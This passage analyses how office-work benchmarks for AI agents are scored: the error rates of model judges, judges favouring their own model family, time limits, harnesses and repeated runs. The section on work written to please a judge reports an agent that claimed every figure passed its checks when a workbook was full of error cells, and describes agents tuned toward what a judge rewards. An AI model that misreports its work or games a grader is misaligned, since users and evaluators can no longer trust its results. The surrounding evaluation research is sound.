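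With the error rates measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge's wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out when the true pass rate is about 44%, which is why the correction hardly changes Claude Opus 4.5's score. If a newer agent truly passed 80% of the workflows, the same judge would report only about 73%. A judge that overstated the scores of 2025 agents could therefore understate those of better, later agents, even if its error rates stayed the same.

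The error rates measured for FINCH's judge may not hold for better agents, which make different mistakes. A judge that easily detects a missing sheet may miss a wrong assumption in a formula. Anyone who uses FINCH's judge on current agents should therefore measure its errors again.

### When error rates don't carry over

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the share of good deliverables changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a deliverable is good. Measuring the judge once would then be enough for every agent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when that condition fails.

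One test used biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. When the correction was applied with one set of error rates for both models, Gemma appeared 33 points behind, with a 95% range of 19 to 49 points, which wrongly ruled out Gemma being the more accurate model.

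Fiedler measures a judge's quality by adding the shares of good and bad work it identifies correctly and subtracting 1. This measure, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good from bad. The correction formula divides by J, so a small J greatly magnifies any error in the numerator. In the biology test, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. FINCH's judge did far better, with a J of 0.79 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's work and 0.62 to 0.67 on GPT-5.1 Pro's. The difference between the two agents may be partly chance, but it is large enough that using the same correction for both is risky.

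A method called prediction-powered inference avoids borrowing error rates from another agent. People grade a random sample of the new agent's deliverables, and the judge grades all of them:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + weight × (judge's pass rate overall − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose people grade 60 of Claude Opus 4.5's deliverables and pass 40%, while the judge passes 45% of the same 60 and 43% of all 172. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 40 + (43 − 45) = 38%. The judge's higher pass rate on the sample indicates that the sample was slightly easier than the full set, and the method adjusts for that. If the judge is poor, the method sets the weight close to zero, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human grades.

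*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared methods of this kind with the older formula and found them more efficient, according to Fiedler's summary. But no correction can fully make up for a judge that barely distinguishes good work from bad. In Fiedler's biology test, prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

### How many human grades a correction needs

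In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge passes 30% of the answers, with a false pass rate of 30% and a false failure rate of 10%. Narrowing the range for the true pass rate to ten percentage points then takes about 200 human grades. FINCH has only 172 deliverables per agent, so people might as well grade them all.

Correcting for a judge's errors is more useful when there is far more material than people could read. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. They labeled 164 pairs by hand and applied the correction to 65,704. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each with a new random selection of papers and slightly different error rates. They still had to assume that the judge was equally accurate on all the pairs.

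Correcting rates with too few human labels can produce impossible results. In the study of product recommendations, one catalog had only three human labels for estimating one of the error rates, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero.

A judge can also be accurate overall but distort the difference between two conditions. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied an automatic system that flagged unsupported claims in models' answers about invented films, cities and scientists. The system agreed 92.4% of the time with reference labels, which came from another AI model rather than from people. But its rate of false alarms ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%, depending on the wording of the prompt. One change of wording appeared to raise unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points, while the reference labels put the increase at 2.3 points, which could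 have been chance.

Crayton's remedy is to compare the net error in each condition. For FINCH, that is each agent's false passes minus its false failures. On net, the judge gave GPT-5.1 Pro six extra passes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven, so the gap between the two agents barely changed.

### Text and visual files in EnterpriseClawBench

Zhong and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, against human scores on 48 deliverables from EnterpriseClawBench, the benchmark made from an AI startup's office sessions. The judge graded half of the deliverables as text. Software converted the other half to images before grading, as it does for spreadsheets, slides, PDFs and web pages.

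The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two graders' rankings of the deliverables agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they have no relationship and −1 if they are exactly opposite.

| | Text | Visual |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverables checked | 24 | 24 |
| Average score from people | 0.476 | 0.666 |
| Average score from the judge | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| Average difference per deliverable | 0.134 | 0.303 |
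| Rank correlation with people | 0.790 | −0.259 |
| Rank correlation with a second model judge | 0.918 | 0.866 |

The model judge ranked the text deliverables much as people did. On the visual ones, it tended slightly to give lower scores to work that people scored higher. It also gave lower scores than people did on average, but that alone wouldn't explain the difference in ranking, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the order unchanged.

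With only 24 deliverables of each type, both correlations are imprecise. A rough 95% range is 0.57 to 0.90 for text and −0.60 to 0.16 for visual files. The judge's ranking of visual files could therefore be unrelated to people's ranking, or even weakly positively correlated with it, rather than reversed. But even with this small sample, a correlation for visual files as high as the one for text is very unlikely. Zhong and colleagues don't say how they chose the 48 deliverables or how many people scored each one, so some of the disagreement could come from the human scores.

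The last row of the table comes from a much larger comparison, in which GPT-5.4 rescored work from all 32 combinations of model and harness. Its ranking closely matched Claude Sonnet 4.6's on 1,853 text cases and 1,428 visual ones. On visual files, the two judges agreed with each other, but the one that Zhong and colleagues checked did not agree with people. Testing the judge only against another model would have missed this problem.

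One possible explanation is that both judges received the same flawed images. If the software splits a wide table across several pages, two models may both penalize it as unreadable, while a person who opens the workbook sees an ordinary table. The models may also have learned similar standards for what makes a good document.

This evidence matters for EnterpriseClawBench's ranking because many office deliverables are visual. It applies less strongly to FINCH, whose judge also receives cell values, formulas and lists of changes, and agreed with people much more often. FINCH doesn't report agreement separately for charts and formatting, where its judge depends most on screenshots.

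### Judges that favor their own model family

A judge may give higher grades to work from the same model, or from other models by the same developer. This is hard to measure because the favored work may simply be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge pairs of answers. The obvious way to measure bias is to compare each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By this method, Qwen appeared biased by 16 percentage points and Yi appeared unbiased, but the result was misleading because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

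The better way to measure a judge's preference for its own model family is to keep the answers the same and change the judge. The Yi judge favored Yi's answers 49.7% of the time, while the other three judges favored them 42.1% of the time, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference for Qwen was the same. Judges from all four families favored their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, although no judge graded its own answers. Much of this preference may come from familiarity, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%.

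Newer models also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The answers carried no model names, so hiding a model's identity is not enough to remove the preference. Revealing the names reduced it slightly.

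Those two studies mainly compare judges with one another. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains a comma or whether code passes a test. It measures how often each judge wrongly passes a failed criterion, then divides the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for other models' answers. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

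On the coding tasks, most judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, which overstates its leniency. It was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and it so rarely passed other models' faulty code that even modest leniency toward its own produced a large ratio. Still, precise criteria did not remove the bias. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted some models' scores by up to ten points. Criteria that penalize an answer for doing something were more vulnerable than criteria that reward it, which is a concern for rubrics with many prohibitions.

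*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found the preference when models graded text that they and other models had written about images, though it was relatively low for GPT-4o. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong family pattern among its judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found none in the three model families it checked, after allowing for how people had scored the same answers. The size of the bias seems to depend on the judge and the task, so benchmark makers need to test their own judges.

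It is unclear from FINCH's figures whether its judge, GPT-5-mini, favors other OpenAI models. Dong and colleagues chose it over GPT-5.1 so that the judge would not be one of the models under test, but both come from OpenAI. GPT-5-mini wrongly passed 16% to 18% of GPT-5.1 Pro's bad deliverables but only 9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, as a family preference would predict. But it also wrongly failed more of GPT-5.1 Pro's good work, 17% to 20% against 12%, which a simple preference would not explain. Perhaps GPT-5.1 Pro's work contained more borderline cases. Having a Claude model grade the same files would test for a family preference directly.

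DAYJOB needs the same check, because its judge and the top-ranked model in finance are both Claude models. The lead may be deserved, but it would be more convincing if a judge from another model family also ranked that model first.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. Another option is to ignore a judge's grades for its own work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) did this in a benchmark for planning chemistry experiments, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. The rule still let GPT-5.4 grade the older GPT-4o. It also left Claude as the only judge of GPT-5.4's work, while most other models had both judges, so the ranking could be affected if one judge was stricter than the other.

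### Work written to please a judge

An agent can also raise its score by producing what a judge rewards, such as length, instead of what the user needs. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which model judges still gave high scores to long medical answers after researchers had paired them with unrelated questions.

Another risk is that an agent's confident claims may raise its score. In EnterpriseClawBench's finance task, one of the two workbooks was full of error cells, yet an agent reported that every figure had passed its checks. The judge detected that the agent had not dealt with the errors and had left out the cash flow analysis, but still gave the work 0.66 out of 1, about the same as the best agent's average for the whole benchmark.

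The problem can grow when developers use a judge's feedback to improve an agent. Zhong and colleagues tried this on a small scale with tasks that involved making web pages. An AI model read an agent's earlier work and the judge's comments on it, then wrote advice for the agent on five new tasks. Advice from GPT-5.5 raised scores by an average of 0.068, while advice from Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered them by 0.094.

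The pages may have improved, but the gains may also come from a closer match to what this judge scores highly. In one task, a user wanted three cute, three-dimensional crown icons. The advice was mostly about page layout and recommended flat icons without shadows, nearly the opposite of the request, yet the score rose from 0.756 to 0.844. Web pages are also visual files, and the judge's rankings of visual files had no clear relationship to people's rankings.

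Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop when a model improves itself using its own grades. The model may move closer to its own preferences without getting better at the task. A second judge from another model family would catch some of this, but the two might share preferences, as the judges in EnterpriseClawBench apparently did. A more reliable test is to have people compare work from before and after the change without knowing which is which.

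## When long runs give valid results

Even a perfect judge can grade only the file an agent produced in one run. The same agent might have done better or worse on a second attempt, with another harness or with more time. Results can vary more on long tasks, because an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows.

### What FINCH's 48 hours measured

In their first abstract for FINCH, Dong and colleagues reported that GPT-5.1 Pro worked for a total of 48 hours and had a pass rate of 38.4%. A reader might imagine an agent working for two days without a break. In fact, the total comes from 172 separate runs that lasted 16.8 minutes on average:

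172 × 16.8 minutes = 2,890 minutes ≈ 48 hours

Dong and colleagues' July 2026 version gives the average instead, which is clearer. The longest run took about an hour, and the agent failed that workflow. Somebody with enough accounts could have started all 172 runs at once and had the results in about an hour.

FINCH's evaluation was therefore long, but its runs were fairly short. Some other benchmarks have much longer runs. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulation in which an agent has to get lamps designed and delivered over two work shifts. One attempt takes OpenAI's Sol model 4 to 10 hours.

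An agent doing many tasks in one long session also has to keep track of them all, which it doesn't have to do in separate runs. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes a test with up to 46 tasks in one six-hour session. FINCH's agents started each workflow afresh, with chat history switched off, so they couldn't confuse one workflow with another.

The time a job takes a person can differ from the time an agent spends on it. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, but an agent may hand in its version much sooner. FINCH's 700 hours of annotation include finding, writing and reviewing the workflows, so they don't measure how long the work takes a person.

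### Pass rates by number of tasks

GPT-5.1 Pro did worse on workflows with more tasks. The table shows the human grades and average times that Dong and colleagues report. The numbers of passes and the 95% ranges follow from their percentages:

| Tasks in the workflow | Workflows | Passed | Pass rate | 95% range | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 18 | 48.6% | 33% to 64% | 13.1 minutes |
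| 2 | 84 | 36 | 42.4% | 32% to 53% | 17.4 minutes |
| 3 | 33 | 11 | 33.3% | 20% to 50% | 18.7 minutes |
| 4 or more | 18 | 1 | 5.6% | 1% to 26% | 17.4 minutes |
| All | 172 | 66 | 38.4% | 31% to 46% | 16.8 minutes |

One count is slightly off. A pass rate of 42.4% fits 36 of 85 workflows, not 36 of 84, but 85 would bring the total to 173. The difference is too small to matter here.

The ranges show how far each pass rate might move with a different set of similar workflows. The table uses the Wilson method, which always keeps the range between 0% and 100%. The simplest formula doesn't work for small groups. For one pass in 18, it gives −5% to 16%, but a pass rate can't be negative. The Wilson method treats the workflows as a random sample, although FINCH did not select them at random.

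The ranges for one, two and three tasks overlap a great deal, so the decline across those groups could be mostly chance. The last group's low pass rate is harder to explain by chance. If its true pass rate were 42%, the combined rate for all the other workflows, the probability of seeing at most one pass in 18 would be less than one in a thousand.

### Do errors simply add up?

Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that accumulate from one step to the next. In the simplest model of this, each task succeeds or fails independently, and the workflow passes only if every task succeeds. An agent that completes each task with probability p then completes a workflow of n tasks with probability pⁿ.

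| Tasks | Observed | Predicted if p = 48.6% | Predicted if p = 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | 48.6% | 62% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 23.7% | 38% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 11.5% | 24% |
| 4 | 5.6% (4 or more) | 5.6% | 15% |

With p set to the pass rate on single tasks, the model predicts far too few passes on workflows with two or three tasks. One possible reason is that the tasks in a workflow share files, so an agent that understands the workbook is likely to get all of them right. In an extreme case, an agent that understood half of the workbooks perfectly and the other half not at all would pass 50% of the workflows, however many tasks they had. The tasks may also differ in size, and a single financial model can be harder than two small edits.

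However, the single-task rate comes from only 37 workflows, and 62% is also within its range. Predictions based on 62% are within the ranges for all four groups, so FINCH is too small to show whether tasks succeed independently. The exact match at four tasks in the third column is a coincidence, since one more pass would have doubled the observed rate to 11.1%.

The number of tasks is also confounded with other factors. Dong and colleagues note that most workflows with four or more tasks involve web search. That means at least ten of these 18 workflows have the web search label, out of only 11 in the whole benchmark. The low pass rate could come from the number of tasks, the difficulty of finding the right data online, or harder subject matter.

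The number of tasks in a workflow is also a poor predictor of how long a run is. The workflows with the most tasks took less time on average than those with three. In March 2026, Dong and colleagues counted Claude Opus 4.6's tool calls in 20 of the workflows. The median was 16. Two web search workflows needed 71 and 107, while the other 18 needed between 6 and 25. The count depended more on the complexity of the work than on the number of tasks.

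A better test would keep the work the same and change only how much of it the agent does in one run. An agent could do all four tasks of a workflow in sequence, then do each task in a separate run that starts from a correct result for the previous one. If it succeeded at every separate task but failed the sequence, accumulated errors would be a convincing explanation. If it failed the web search both times, the search would be the problem.

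### A simulated workday

FINCH's published scores are for models from 2025, so they don't show how well current agents handle work with many parts. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) provides newer evidence from 56 simulated workdays of nine hours each. The agent has nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It has to keep up with routine duties while running a project whose subtasks only the colleagues can complete, and new events keep changing its priorities. The nine hours are simulated time and don't show how long the agent actually runs.

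An agent solves a workday only if it completes every required duty and does nothing forbidden. Of the 18 models tested, Claude Fable 5.2 solved the most workdays, 69.6%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 55.4%. Thirteen models solved fewer than 20%.

A rule like this requires great reliability. If a workday had 20 duties and each succeeded independently, an agent would need to complete each one 98.2% of the time to solve 69.6% of the workdays. The best agent can therefore complete many duties in a long simulated day, so FINCH's one pass in 18 is a poor guide to what agents can do now. But a simulated company doesn't test whether an agent can cope with old, badly organized workbooks.

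The two best scores correspond to 39 and 31 of the 56 workdays. If each model made one attempt per workday, the 95% confidence intervals are 57% to 80% and 42% to 68%. Claude Fable 5.2 is probably better at this work, but 56 workdays are too few to measure its lead precisely.

### What changes while an evaluation is under way

Human grading is slow, and companies update their products often. Dong and colleagues used the latest models available for their final round of experiments and ignored later updates, which avoids mixing results from different versions. Suppose an agent passes 38% of the workflows before an update and 45% afterwards, and the update arrives after 100 of 172 runs. The overall score would be about 41%, which describes neither version. A company can also change a product's tools or hidden instructions without renaming the model, so the model's name doesn't fully identify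 what was tested.

The web changes too. The chat products tested in FINCH could browse it, and statistical agencies sometimes revise old figures, so an agent tested a year later could find a figure that no longer matches the reference output. It could also find the reference output itself, because FINCH's answers are now online.

Cole and colleagues deal with this by giving agents a saved copy of the web from 1 October 2026, so every agent can read the same pages whenever the test takes place. The copy doesn't control for what a model learned in training. Five models did every task with and without web access, and their average scores barely changed. But engineers' methods are often in a model's training data, while a finance task may depend on a recent figure that isn't, so web access could matter more for finance.

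### One program or 200 turns

Dong and colleagues tested two kinds of system on FINCH. The chat products, ChatGPT and Claude, could work in many steps. The other models ran through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model. Each of these had to write a single program that did the whole job, and if the program crashed, the workflow failed. Garre and colleagues gave agents much more freedom in GDP.xlsx, their benchmark of questions about workbooks:

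| | FINCH, chat products | FINCH, through an API | GDP.xlsx |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent works | In many steps, correcting errors as it goes | One program, with no second try | Up to 200 turns |
| Time limit | None reported | 10 minutes for the session that runs the program | 60 minutes per attempt and 600 seconds per model call |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The 10-minute limit applies to running the program, not to the model's thinking beforehand, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60 minutes. Having only one attempt is probably a bigger handicap. An agent that guesses the wrong column from a confusing heading can normally look at the result and try again, but a model that writes one program has no chance to notice the mistake.

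GPT-5.1, run through the API, passed 32.0% of FINCH's workflows, while GPT-5.1 Pro, run in ChatGPT, passed 41.9%. The same model judge graded both. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of working in steps, because the Pro product may also use more computation on each answer.

The API tests also cut off large files. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and each model can take in only a limited number at a time. Dong and colleagues reserved 32,000 tokens for the answer and removed data from the end of the spreadsheet if the rest didn't fit. Suppose a workbook takes up 300,000 tokens. GPT-5.1 has room for 400,000, so it would receive the whole file. Qwen 3 Max has room for 256,000, which leaves 224,000 for the file, so it would lose the last quarter. The model would receive a notice that data was missing, but it still couldn't read a total at the bottom of the last sheet. For such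 a workflow, the score partly measures how much text a model can take in.

### How a time limit can change the ranking

OWE-Bench shows that the ranking of two agents can depend on how much time they have. Cole and colleagues ran six models with time limits ranging from 1/128 of the full limit to the full limit. With an eighth of the time or less, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 percentage points. With a quarter of the time, the two were level, and with the full limit, Claude Fable 5.2 led by 10 points.

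GPT-6 Astra works almost until the time limit, however long it is, while Claude Fable 5.2 stops on its own after using 82% to 88% of the time allowed.

A time limit can affect an agent's score even if the agent never reaches it. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft and changed nothing else. It scored 14.3 points higher when told it had eight hours, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the shorter limit, it often stopped after about an hour. GLM-5.3 scored the same whether it had eight hours or sixteen.

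An agent can keep improving its work on these engineering tasks, but many office jobs have a clearer end. An agent that has corrected a ranking has little reason to continue for another three hours. A financial model or a long report can also benefit from more checking, though, so benchmark makers should report both the time limit they stated to the agent and the time it used.

### Counting or excluding unfinished attempts

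Some attempts end without an answer. In GDP.xlsx, Garre and colleagues leave out attempts that time out or fail because of the model's provider. But if an agent reaches the 200-turn limit or the software detects that it is stuck, they grade the attempt as an empty answer, which always fails.

The choice can make a large difference. Suppose two agents each make 100 attempts:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
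|---|---|---|
| Passed | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answer | 60 | 30 |
| Out of time | 0 | 30 |
| Pass rate if time-outs count as failures | 40% | 40% |
| Pass rate without the time-outs | 40% | 57% |

Both agents delivered 40 correct answers, but B looks much better if its time-outs are excluded. The effect can be even larger on a single task: an agent that times out on four of five attempts and passes the fifth has a pass rate of 20% if time-outs count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. Hard tasks probably cause more time-outs, so excluding time-outs tends to remove an agent's failures.

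GDP.xlsx's limits of 200 turns and one hour can also treat the same behavior differently. An agent reaches the turn limit first only if its turns average less than 18 seconds. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a way that the software doesn't detect and would never stop on its own. If each turn takes 15 seconds, it reaches the turn limit after 50 minutes and fails. If the provider is busy and each turn takes 30 seconds, it runs out of time after 120 turns and the attempt doesn't count, so slow responses from the provider could raise the agent's score.

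There is good reason to exclude some attempts, such as those where a server crashes, because their results don't measure the agent's ability. *OS-Omni* (2026), which describes a benchmark for agents that operate computers and phones, recommends leaving such failures out of comparisons between people and agents and reporting them separately. An agent that works too slowly is different, because a user who could wait only an hour would have no answer. It would be fairer to repeat the attempts that crashed, include those where the agent ran out of time in the score, and publish the number of each.

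OWE-Bench partly solves the problem of runs that reach their limit by letting agents submit a version of their work at any time. The grader uses the last version submitted, so these runs can still earn a score. This would suit many spreadsheet tasks, since an unfinished workbook can be saved.

### The same model in four harnesses

The harness can matter as much as the limits. Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several harnesses on the 120 audited tasks of EnterpriseClawBench. It scored between 0.62 and 0.64 out of 1 in Claude Code, DeepAgents and OpenClaw, but only 0.458 in Hermes. Two other Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, also did worse in Hermes.

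The logs suggest this happened because Hermes interfered with how Claude models tend to work, which is to explore the files, run short programs and repair their work in several rounds. Hermes often blocked these actions until somebody approved them, or passed the blocked work to a second agent. It also cut off long records of earlier steps before the agent had written its output file. Some sessions therefore ended with no usable deliverable, although the same model often completed the same task in another harness.

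The drop of at least 0.16 is large compared with the differences between models. When Zhong and colleagues ran four models in DeepAgents on all 852 tasks, the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.017 apart. The scores come from a model judge that ranked visual files poorly, but the judge is unlikely to explain the drop because a missing file is easy to detect.

A company choosing an agent should therefore compare model and harness combinations. Someone who tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 only in Hermes would conclude that the model was weak at office work. Approval checks may still be sensible in a real office, where an agent could delete something important. If the office uses them, a test with a person available to approve actions would be more informative than one where nobody answers.

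### Success once, at least once and every time

An agent can also get different results under the same conditions, because models usually choose their words partly at random. Dong and colleagues ran the API models with a setting that allows some randomness and gave each model one attempt per workflow, so their results can't show whether a pass was reliable or lucky.

Researchers therefore repeat each task and report one or more of three measures. If an agent has a chance p of passing a particular task, they are:

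- **Success on one attempt (pass@1):** p
- **Success on at least one of k attempts (pass@k):** 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- **Success on all k attempts (pass^k):** pᵏ

The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Two agents with the same pass@1 can have very different results on the other measures. Suppose that agent A always passes six of ten tasks and never passes the other four, while agent B has a 60% chance on every task:

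| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 60% |
| At least one of five | 60% | 99% |
| All five | 60% | 8% |

Agent A is much easier to work with because its user can learn which jobs to give it, whereas Agent B can do every job but nobody knows when it will fail.

In practice, p is unknown, and researchers estimate the measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent passes c of n runs, its estimated chance of passing all k attempts is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. For an agent that passes 18 of 20 runs, the estimate for five attempts is 8,568 out of 15,504 groups, or 55%. Raising the observed pass rate of 90% to the fifth power gives 59%, and this shortcut is too high on average.

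*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured all three for 507 tasks in the benchmark ThinkingBox-Bench. The tasks include changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim and giving an employee access to software. The companies, records and customers are simulated. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and a program checked the final state of the database.

| | One attempt | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
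|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | | 47.53% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | | 17.60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% |

Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 attempts on nearly half of the tasks. If its chance of passing had been 66.5% on every task, it would have done so on only about 0.03% of them. Its reliability therefore varied greatly between tasks, as with agent A above. Qwen3.8-27B was closer to agent B. It always passed 11% of the tasks, never passed another 11%, and passed about half of its attempts on the remaining 78%.

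These repetitions are fair only if each one starts with the same data. If one attempt had already refunded a customer, the next agent would find nothing to refund. Li and colleagues therefore reset the database every time. They couldn't make the conversations identical, though, because an AI model plays the customer and may answer differently, so some of the variation between runs may come from the customer rather than the agent.

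The right measure depends on the use. For a report that an office needs every month, success on all attempts is the most relevant. *ShellBench* (2026) notes that APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, reports how often agents succeed on all eight of eight attempts. Success on at least one attempt is useful only if somebody can recognize the good result, and checking 20 workbooks to find it might take longer than doing the job.

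For the seven strongest models on OWE-Bench, the best of eight attempts scored 14 to 18 points higher than the average attempt. Across the benchmark, an agent could capture about half of the possible gain without help by choosing the attempt that did best on the test cases it could see. If time is limited, more attempts may not be the best use of it. On five tasks, one full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average than whichever of two half-length runs did better on the visible test cases.

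### How much would a score change on a second try?

Repeated runs answer a different question from adding more tasks. The uncertainty in an average score has two sources:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance between runs ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

More runs reduce only the second source of uncertainty. Claude Opus 5 made 10,140 attempts at Li and colleagues' tasks, 20 per task. If these were all independent, the standard error of its score, a measure of its likely error, would be about 0.5 percentage points. But attempts at the same task are related, so Li and colleagues group them by task when they calculate the uncertainty, and they get 1.91 points. With only one attempt per task, it would have been about 2.1 points. The other 19 attempts per task therefore made the average only slightly more precise, though they provided a lot of information about the agent's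 reliability.

For Qwen3.8-27B, whose results varied more from run to run, the standard error fell from about 2.2 to 1.6 points. Cole and colleagues likewise found that OWE-Bench scores vary far more between tasks than between runs.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much FINCH scores would vary if somebody reran the same agent on the same workflows. If GPT-5.1 Pro varied between runs as much as Claude Opus 5 did, its score would typically differ from its long-run average by about 1.5 points. If it varied as much as Qwen3.8-27B, the difference would be about 2.8 points. Shifts of this size, between three and five workflows, could change the order of two closely matched agents, but they are unlikely to explain the 13.4-point gap between GPT-5.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

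Comparing two agents task by task can reduce the uncertainty further, because both face the same hard and easy tasks. In OWE-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6% (95% range 46.2% to 63.0%) and GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2% (36.5% to 51.9%). Although these ranges overlap, Claude Fable 5.2's lead is convincing at the full time limit, because the range for the average difference on the same task is 3.7 to 17.1 points in its favor.

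The top of the GDP.xlsx leaderboard needs the same kind of comparison. Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3%. Five attempts per task make each score steadier, but there are only 70 tasks, and the standard error for Gemini 4 Argon could be as high as 5.8 points. The two totals alone aren't enough to tell whether the eight-point gap would hold on a new set of tasks.

### What a report of long runs should disclose

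A reader who wants to interpret or repeat a set of long runs needs more than the model's name and its score. The most important details are:

- **The system:** the exact versions of the model and harness, the tools and web access, and the dates of the runs.
- **The limits:** the maximum time, turns and text, and what the instructions told the agent about them.
- **The attempts:** how many runs each task had, and whether the score counts one success, any success or success every time.
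- **The unfinished runs:** how many ended because of a time limit, a turn limit or a technical failure, and how each kind affected the score.
- **The resources:** how much time and money the agent used. Zhong and colleagues publish the average cost and running time for all 32 combinations of model and harness in their main comparison.
- **The uncertainty:** a range for the score, and whether it allows for different tasks, repeated runs or both.

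Publishing the result of every run would let other researchers recalculate most of this. They could count time-outs as failures, compare two agents task by task, or leave out the tasks that need the web. Cole and colleagues have released the logs of their agents' runs, which also show what happened before each result.

For FINCH, a table with one row per workflow would help a lot. It could list the number of tasks, whether the agent searched the web, how long the run took, why it ended and whether it passed. Running even 30 randomly chosen workflows a second time would then give a first estimate of how often the same agent gets a different result. At 16.8 minutes each, those runs would take about eight and a half hours, or much less if run in parallel.
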